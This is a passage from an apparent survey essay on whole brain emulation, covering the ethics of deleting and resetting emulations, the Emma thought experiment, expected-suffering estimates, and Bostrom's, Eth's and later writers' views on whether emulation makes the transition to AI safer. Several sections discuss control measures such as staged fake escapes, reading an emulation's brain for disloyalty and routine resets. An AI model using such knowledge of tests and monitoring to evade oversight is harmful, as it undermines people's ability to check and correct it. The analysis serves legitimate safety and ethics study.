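Unlike a mouse, a person can consent to being scanned. But most people expect the scan to destroy the brain, and Live Science compares such a scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. The volunteer may also wake up as an emulation with the equivalent of brain damage, and Sandberg thought researchers would then have a duty to care for her.

By his principle, it would be wrong to shut down an emulation if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a human in the same condition. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he foresaw a large number of emulation "patients" who use up resources, teach researchers nothing more and have no realistic chance of a cure. At the 2026 estimate of $350 million a year to run one emulation, 100 patients would cost $35 billion a year. A company facing that bill would have a strong motive to decide that its failed emulations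 feel nothing.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2003 that nobody should build conscious software. He compared it to engineering infants with mental disabilities to study their development, which no ethics committee in a democratic country should approve. He also warned that the first conscious machines might have severe deficits and be aware of them, with nobody to represent their interests. The comparison suits early emulation well because researchers would look for faults by running minds that have them.

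### Pausing, deletion and legal standing

Researchers could pause a damaged emulation instead of deleting her. She would feel nothing, storing her would cost far less than running her, and somebody might later learn to repair her. Sandberg asked whether people should store such emulations indefinitely, but didn't answer the question. If nobody ever restarts a paused emulation, the result is the same as death. Even a healthy emulation can lose much from a long pause, because her friends keep ageing. Sandberg also raised the possibility of a right to run in real time, so that emulations could take part in ordinary society.

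Sandberg thought deletion was hard to judge because death is bad for several reasons that usually occur together. It may involve suffering, and it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup loses only her memories since the backup, which he called a partial death. If an employer reset Hanson's contract lawyer every morning for ten years, she would lose only a day of memories each time but about 3,650 days in all.

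The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives another reason to treat deletion differently from killing in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Quantum physics forbids perfect copying of an unknown state, so it may be impossible to copy a living brain exactly, whereas anyone can copy an emulation. Aaronson thinks this difference could support a workable moral code without settling whether emulations are conscious. It might excuse deleting a copy when an identical one survives, but it wouldn't excuse causing an emulation pain, because having a backup doesn't reduce the pain.

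The law would also have to deal with copies. According to Live Science, Sandberg asked whether a contract or marriage binds every copy, whether each copy is guilty of a crime the original committed, and how to stop someone from winning an election by copying herself. He also proposed that emulations should have strict privacy and should either own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body.

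Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, objects that the people enforcing such laws could abuse their power just as the emulations' makers could. He prefers competition, in which emulations who earn money could hire protection agencies and leave any that treated them badly, or choose among countries that wanted their taxes. This would help a well-paid emulation, but in Hanson's economy most have nothing left after paying for hardware, and a worker who is reset every morning can't remember that yesterday's agency mistreated her. Chomanski concedes that animals couldn't use such a market, so he suggests letting people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

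### What safety testing does to the emulation

Shulman and Salamon both relied on routine testing and resetting to make emulations trustworthy, and Shulman also relied on mass deletion. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a similar programme from the point of view of Emma, a fictional emulated woman.

In their story, which begins in 2080, a company builds Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is an incoherent average of their brains. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and after about a million more she can think clearly. Engineers then trick her into believing she has escaped, and they erase her memory and adjust her brain when they dislike what she does. They make her feel stress or fear whenever she has thoughts they don't want her to have. For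 office work, they keep returning her to a state in which she believes she has just napped and is starting work after a holiday.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Most methods in the earlier safety proposals correspond to at least one of these.

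| Method | Purpose in the safety proposals | Possible wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staged situations | To find out what a copy does under pressure | Deception, suffering |
| Reading her simulated brain | To detect disloyalty early | Surveillance |
| Regular resets | To stop her values from changing | Brainwashing, stunting |
| Deleting failed copies | To free computers for better ones | Destruction |
| Narrow, fixed roles | To make the whole group predictable | Confinement, disenfranchisement |

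Bradley and Saad argue that nobody should build such systems until the company can avoid or justify all ten wrongs, along with any that people haven't thought of. They don't claim that it could never treat Emma well. One stage of testing lasts about ten million years of Emma's own time but just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, that would require about a million emulations running at once, roughly 500 times as many as the world's AI chips could run in 2026, so a real programme would have to be far smaller, at least at first.

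Deception is the hardest wrong to remove, because a test of how Emma behaves when she thinks nobody can stop her works only if she believes it. A company that was honest with her would know less about her. Salamon's case for emulation can avoid part of this problem, because it begins with a faithful copy of someone people already trust. But if the copy needs as much testing and correction as Emma, knowing the original person gives the makers very little assurance.

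### Who could object?

An emulation might not be conscious, in which case it could not be wronged. Chomanski cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who argues that consciousness might depend on the brain's particular hardware, for example on how it exchanges information between electrical and chemical forms. An emulation that simulates only neurons might then behave like a person but feel nothing.

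Sandberg hoped that people would learn something by emulating a person and asking the emulation whether she feels conscious or is in pain. Her answer could reveal that something is wrong with the copy, but it probably couldn't settle the philosophical dispute over whether an emulation can be conscious. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky points out that a detailed enough model of him would say it seems to have experiences, for much the same reason that he says so. Someone who thinks consciousness requires biology would expect the same words from an unconscious copy.

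Yudkowsky worried that any powerful mind trying to predict people accurately might build internal models that are themselves people. De novo AI could therefore raise a similar moral problem, and Bradley and Saad extend their argument to the successors of today's language models. So the possibility of suffering doesn't automatically favor de novo AI over emulation. It is a stronger objection to emulation if copying a conscious brain is more likely to produce experience than other ways of making a mind.

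Consent is a weaker defence for the emulations that would come first than for later ones. If the lawyer understands that her copies will be reset and deleted, and agrees before the scan, each copy wakes up remembering that she agreed. A copy might still change her mind, and the reset would then replace her with one who hasn't. Bradley and Saad add that consent has to be informed, which is difficult when the safety tests depend on deceiving her. They also discuss shaping an emulation's values so that she welcomes her treatment, but engineers would have to do a great deal to Emma before she had any values. Animals cannot consent, nor can a generic emulation before she exists, and a badly damaged copy may be unable to say that she has changed her mind.

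Hanson expected emulations to have lives worth living, even on subsistence wages. But he was describing workers whom employers had selected for being sane and productive, so we can infer little from this about the failed copies that came before them. Bradley and Saad doubt that later happiness could make up for those failures, just as a generous gift to a stranger doesn't make up for stealing from someone else. People who simply add up well-being can reject this and hold that billions of contented workers would outweigh a few thousand miserable prototypes. But if de novo AI does nearly all the work more cheaply, as now seems likely, the prototypes may suffer without those billions of workers ever existing.

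A company could also argue that if it held back, a crueller rival would succeed first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, together they create the race they use as an excuse.

### A rough expected cost

Let *p* be the probability that the emulations can suffer as people do, *N* the number of faulty runs before a project succeeds, and *s* the average number of days of severe suffering in a run if they can. The expected cost is

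*C* = *p* × *N* × *s*

Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to assign a probability of at least 50 per cent to Emma being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to assign less than 1 per cent to her having interests comparable to a human's. The other numbers are illustrative. A very careful project might need only 100 faulty runs. Shulman imagined training experiments on "thousands or millions" of copies, so ten rounds of a million copies each could use 10 million.

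| Case | *p* | *N* | *s* (days) | Expected days of severe suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 10% | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Suffering very unlikely | 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Suffering as likely as not | 50% | 10,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Mild faults | 10% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Severe faults | 10% | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Few runs | 10% | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Very many runs | 10% | 10,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

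Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the estimated suffering, so *N* matters most because it has the widest plausible range. It varies by a factor of 100,000, compared with 50 for *p* and 100 for *s*. Philosophers argue mostly about *p*, but a project has much more control over *N* and *s*, which it would lower by applying "reduce" and "refine" from the three Rs.

The average doesn't show how the risk is distributed. In the middle case there is a 90 per cent chance of no suffering and a 10 per cent chance of 10,000 days (about 27 years). Running more copies doesn't even out the risk, because if one faulty emulation can suffer, the others probably can too. *Replication Ethics* (2017) discusses how much moral weight replicated emulations carry. If identical runs count as a single experience, *N* is smaller than it looks, but copies in a training experiment differ by design.

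The 10 million one-day runs in the last row of the table would be too expensive with early emulation, costing almost $10 trillion at $40,000 an hour. After a 20-year hardware overhang, they would cost about $9 billion at $39 an hour, so an overhang could also multiply the number of emulations that suffer.

A million days is about 2,700 years. Someone who weighs harms against benefits could accept that much suffering for even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction. But the emulation research would have to reduce that risk, and participants in the 2011 workshop tentatively thought that speeding up the research would not.

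### Fruit flies in video games

Fruit flies now offer a practical test of the principle of analogy. In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, showed a model of a whole fly brain controlling a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model can't form memories, because its connections don't change.

After the male fly's map appeared on 3 September, people connected it to games. IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) covered one attempt. Within weeks there were hundreds of demonstrations, including a fly that lives on a computer desktop and another that plays *Super Mario 64*. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) felt that something about the demonstrations was wrong, though he thought the model was unlikely to be sentient and didn't want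 the experiments to stop.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, argues more firmly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't connect sensation to movement through the model in a full loop. The virtual fly that seems to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* has learned one track, can't play others, and makes little use of what it sees. Sandberg's principle allows for countervailing evidence of this kind.

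Eon's model is a somewhat harder case because the brain's wiring does control a body. Its simple model neurons leave out most of the brain's chemistry, which is a better reason to doubt that it can feel pain than its lack of memory, since people with severe amnesia still feel pain.

The principle would give little protection to even a perfect fly emulation. Ars Technica notes that laboratory rules place few restrictions on what researchers do to invertebrates, and people think little of swatting flies at home. Treating the emulation "correspondingly" would permit nearly everything in the September demonstrations. If flies suffer, applying the principle would extend that neglect to software, where one person can start thousands of copies in an afternoon.

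The possibility of suffering would be much harder to dismiss in a mouse emulation than in a fly emulation. If someone released a working mouse emulation as freely as the map of the fly brain, anyone could download it and do things to it that British scientists need a licence to do to a live mouse.

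## The question after 2013: Bostrom's Superintelligence and later judgments

Much of the later writing on whether emulation would make AI safer starts from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom collected arguments that people at the two institutes had been having since 2008, and asked whether anyone should promote emulation as a route to machine intelligence. His answer would have been mostly familiar to anyone who had attended the 2011 workshop, but he questioned the supposed advantages of emulation more systematically than earlier writers had.

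*Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of that part of the book, lists three such advantages and Bostrom's doubts about each.

| Claimed advantage | Who had argued for it | Bostrom's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People know how human minds behave | Salamon | They know much less about modified emulations, and designers could make an AI easy to understand |
| Emulations would inherit human values | Yudkowsky (in part), Salamon | Copying values may take more precision than copying a useful worker, and humans are often not nice |
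| Change would be slower | Hanson, Eckersley and Sandberg | It might not be slower, and slow change has its own dangers |

The point about precision seems to be new. Clients of Hanson's emulated contract lawyer would notice if she drafted bad contracts, but might never notice that she had stopped caring about strangers. A company could therefore stop improving its emulations once they did their jobs well, even if they weren't yet good people. On human nature, one member of the reading group suggested emulating elephants, which don't hunt or make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

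Bostrom saw two reasons why emulations might take off more slowly than AI. Emulations use computing power less efficiently, so they would have less spare hardware to expand into. An AI might also merge all available computers into one giant intellect, while emulations would only become faster and more numerous. A slower takeoff would give people a better chance of keeping control, but it would also make competition among several powers more likely, a danger Bostrom had been warning about since 2004. Hanson, by contrast, had counted gradual change only as a benefit.

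Bostrom kept the workshop's worry that emulation research would produce neuromorphic AI, and was more definite about the order of events. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for general readers published in The Conversation the same year, he expected the research to lead first to neuromorphic AI, then to a crude emulation with "a distorted human-ish mind", and only after that to a faithful copy.

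### A second transition

Bostrom considered AI the more powerful technology in the end, so even if emulation came first and went well, people would still have to survive AI's arrival. Salamon had made a similar point in 2011 when she called a world with emulations unstable. She asked how emulations could help with the transition to AI, whereas Bostrom treated that transition as a further risk that counted against emulation.

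Bostrom thought the second transition, from emulation to AI, would be easier than a direct transition to AI. This was partly for reasons Salamon had given: the supervisors would be fast, and the front-runner would have a long lead. He also thought AI's arrival would be less explosive in a world where fast digital minds were already common. He concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk of the two transitions is unclear.

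The inequality for Salamon's talk, *q* × *r* > *p*, helps to explain why people disagree about this. If *p* is the chance of success by going straight to AI and *q* the chance of getting through the emulation stage, the AI built by emulations needs a success rate of at least

*r* = *p*/*q*

If *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 14 per cent, the workshop's estimate for de novo AI, *r* has to reach only 15.6 per cent. If *p* is instead 90 per cent, *r* has to reach 100 per cent. An extra transition is therefore a much greater drawback for somebody who expects the direct route to work than for somebody who expects it to fail.

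According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation was better for people who doubt that humans can solve the problem of controlling AI, and for those who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. If one is far ahead, extra money can't change which arrives first. By late 2026, de novo AI was so far ahead that the two could no longer be expected to arrive at about the same time.

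People who care only about those already alive have a separate reason to hurry, because advanced technology might save them from dying of old age. Hanson included deaths from delay in his own list in 2011. But the reading-group summary points out that the same people should become more cautious once they have a reasonable chance of a very long life by some other means, since they would then lose more in a catastrophe.

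### Eth's J-curve

Eth accepted in 2017 that neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous of the three kinds, but disputed Bostrom's apparent preference for de novo AI over emulation. The paper plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve, with de novo AI on the left. Safety falls at first as the design borrows more from the brain, because the AI becomes messier and harder to align with any chosen values. Near the right-hand end, it rises steeply to above its starting level, because a near-perfect copy of the brain brings human values with it.

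Eth placed a generic human brain between neuromorphic AI and emulation. This is a problem for emulation's supporters if Schons is right that the first emulations will be generic, because those emulations might still be in the dip.

The paper's main argument is that a mistake with emulation would be easier to survive. Brains tolerate small errors, and psychiatrists already know something about recognising dangerous people. The world also contained seven billion human-level minds, and none had taken it over. This last comparison is weak because those people want different things and cannot copy themselves. Shulman's 2010 paper was about what might happen with minds that share goals and can be copied.

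Eth agreed with Bostrom that the later move to de novo AI would be the larger risk, but thought emulations would handle it better than humans. Eth argued that people would probably choose to upload somebody more ethical than themselves, at least while the technology was new and publicly debated. Because they think faster, emulations could also give an AI far more feedback about human values than people can. And if a team of very capable emulations couldn't build a safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed. Eth conceded that Hanson's economy would select workers for profitability instead of ethics and might make the race to AI tighter. Nesov's objection from 2012 also applies, since careless teams could use emulations too.

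Eth's most original proposal was to fund research on nanoscale probes, tiny devices that record the chemistry inside a living brain. He thought that emulation would probably require them and that neuromorphic AI could do without them, so probes would help emulation catch up with neuromorphic AI. They might also help neuromorphic AI catch up with de novo AI, but Eth expected that race to be less close, so a gain of a few years would be less likely to change the winner.

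The effect could be small. In an example with invented numbers, neuromorphic AI is expected three years before emulation, with a standard deviation of five years, and 15 years after de novo AI, with a standard deviation of 15 years. If probes shorten both gaps by two years, and the gaps vary independently, the chance that neuromorphic AI comes first falls only from 11.5 to 11.2 per cent. Zanichelli and colleagues have since judged that nobody will record whole mammalian brains at single-cell resolution in the foreseeable future. If they and Eth are both right, human emulation is a very long way off.

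### The 80,000 Hours review

In *Whole brain emulation*, a review for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2022) adapts six considerations from Bostrom's book and remains unsure whether speeding up emulation would be good. Hilton is more confident that research on governing emulation could be important. Salamon had asked eleven years earlier for somebody to look into whether to pursue emulation at all, but Hilton knew of nobody working on that question full time.

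One of the six considerations is that emulation should be more predictable than other AI. Researchers would very likely emulate a simple animal such as the worm *C. elegans* before a human, so the world would get a warning. That warning has not come yet. The most advanced worm model found for *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* in 2026, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movements but cannot learn and is not a copy of any individual worm.

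Hilton thought work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other kinds of AI were very dangerous and the research made emulation substantially more likely to come first. The second condition was already doubtful in 2022, and rapid progress in AI soon made it more doubtful.

### Advocates in a hurry

That progress persuaded some people that emulation was urgent. In May 2023 Sandberg and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute brought thirty researchers together near Oxford to ask whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough to matter. According to their report, the strategy can work only if AGI does not arrive extremely soon, effort can accelerate emulation a great deal, and the acceleration does not create other risks.

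Some speakers were very optimistic. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years, and thought a scan showing every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, presented an uploading plan that assumed AGI was ten years away. The organiser of a later online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, found the proposal "huge if true" and invited Sandberg to discuss it.

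Three and a half years after the workshop, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning a human brain would cost about $4 billion, even with faster microscopes than anyone has yet combined with the necessary tissue preparation. The workshop's prizes totaled $6,000, and the largest went towards a survey of scanning methods.

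Advocates had a fallback argument. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience might be useful long before anyone completes an emulation, for example through fast brain-computer connections that help people align AI. The workshop's third prize went to a project on such connections. This reverses the 2011 spillover argument by treating partial results as a reason to start.

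### Too late to matter

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, doubted in 2019 that emulation could help people keep up with AI. He compared people to horses, saying that little could have been done to help horses compete with cars, according to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019).

The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes this case in detail and reopens the question of order that Yudkowsky had raised in 2008. Its new evidence is costs and scanning times based on real equipment. It argues that emulated workers would be slow, expensive and late, and also considers whether AI builders could study an emulation as a specimen of human values. Armstrong's idea of asking what an emulation would advise after a thousand years is similar. At the essay's top speed of five times human, running the emulation for that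 long would take 200 years, so an AI would have to predict the answer. The essay argues that a specimen is probably unnecessary, since language models already contain a rich picture of human values and researchers can interview living people instead of killing someone to scan their brain.

It then estimates what $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would achieve. Emulations could matter only if governments halted AI development for long enough to finish them, so the money helps only if it gets them finished just before such a moratorium collapses. Let *T* be the months needed to build an emulation after AGI and Δ the months that the earlier spending saves. At the rate of collapse that makes the saving most valuable, the chance that it decides the matter is about

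Δ / (*e* × *T*)

where *e* is about 2.718. The essay takes *T* as 12 months. It takes Δ as only 0.3, because an advanced AI would redo most of the earlier work. That gives 0.9 per cent, which the essay lowers to 0.3 per cent because the collapse rate is unlikely to be the ideal one. It allows a 1 per cent chance that there is a moratorium and emulations are useful in it, and supposes that having them in time would then cut existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplied together,

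0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or three chances in a million.

The inputs are guesses, and the essay calls the model very stylised. Giving a useful moratorium a 10 per cent chance makes the answer ten times as large. The guess for Δ is more doubtful, because it relies on AI quickly replacing years of laboratory experience, while the essay's timetable depends on physical work that AI can't speed up.

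### Harmful unless it succeeds

A second recent essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, opposes the research for nearly the opposite reason. Posted on LessWrong by TsviBT, it accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but revives the 2011 worry that AI companies would use the partial results first. It argues that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem does harm, and that any given project is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

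TsviBT's essay adds several points to the 2011 argument. Brain areas, cell types and timescales differ enormously in how hard they are to measure, so a project can't go from nothing to emulating a complete person in one step. TsviBT also names a likely customer, Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding. One of its neuroscientists wants to find the brain's "core algorithm". TsviBT concedes that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, and attributes this to how little progress brain emulation has made. That may be right, but it could also be because AI companies have no use for the results.

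The essay's best new argument is that researchers who can't measure how some part of the brain works may use machine learning to fill the gap, training a model until the whole emulation performs well. Each such addition makes the emulation more capable but no more human. An emulated lawyer built this way might behave like the original for thirty seconds and then drift, because some of its learning rules were never hers. This is a problem even for a project that keeps all its results secret, and it weakens the main reason for trusting an emulation.

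The comments below the essay also revisited the question of how much short-lived copies can do. Shulman had imagined copies that work for an hour and then disappear. TsviBT doubted that chains of copies each lasting two or even thirty minutes could solve the problem of AI safety, found five to ten hours more plausible, and guessed that a month would probably be enough. An emulation that can't form lasting memories would presumably fail well before a month was up.

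Another commenter defended emulation because researchers can practise on flies, mice and monkeys, and can compare an emulated mouse's behaviour with a real one's. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI is aligned. The commenter thought success with chimpanzees would probably make a safe human emulation possible, but admitted to offering no evidence for this.

The two critical essays partly undercut each other. Research too slow to produce an emulation before AGI probably won't give AI companies much they can use either, and the "too late" essay estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. But if emulation could advance fast enough to matter, it would produce powerful partial results while AI companies could still use them. Advocates therefore have trouble answering one essay without strengthening the other.

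### Mapping the drives instead

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, has a proposal that may avoid this problem because it doesn't require an emulation. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he agreed with TsviBT about projects that aim at a complete human copy. But he wanted a wiring map of the whole brain, chiefly to learn about the "Steering Subsystem", his name for the regions that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. If people can be kind because of how those regions work, an AI with similar drives might be kind too.

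This reopens the question, raised by Wei Dai after the 2011 workshop, of which parts of emulation research help AI companies least. Byrnes argues that the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns. He thinks the cortex uses much the same method throughout, so researchers can already investigate it through thousands of small studies, and a whole-brain map would add little. The drives come from a few thousand separate groups of neurons, each with its own peculiarities. He estimates that researchers characterise about ten a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could show which ones to study first.

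TsviBT doubted that anyone could reliably pick out the safe projects, and compared the search to shopping at a used-car lot that probably has one good deal the buyer can't identify. People had often justified speeding up AI a little for the sake of safety, with bad results. Byrnes answered that speeding up AI should count heavily against a project without automatically ruling it out, and that each argument still has to be judged on its merits.

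He is probably right about that, but timing is a problem for him too. He hopes for a basic human map by about 2040, or after 2050 if money is short, and expects researchers to need years to understand it. He also thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive within twenty years.
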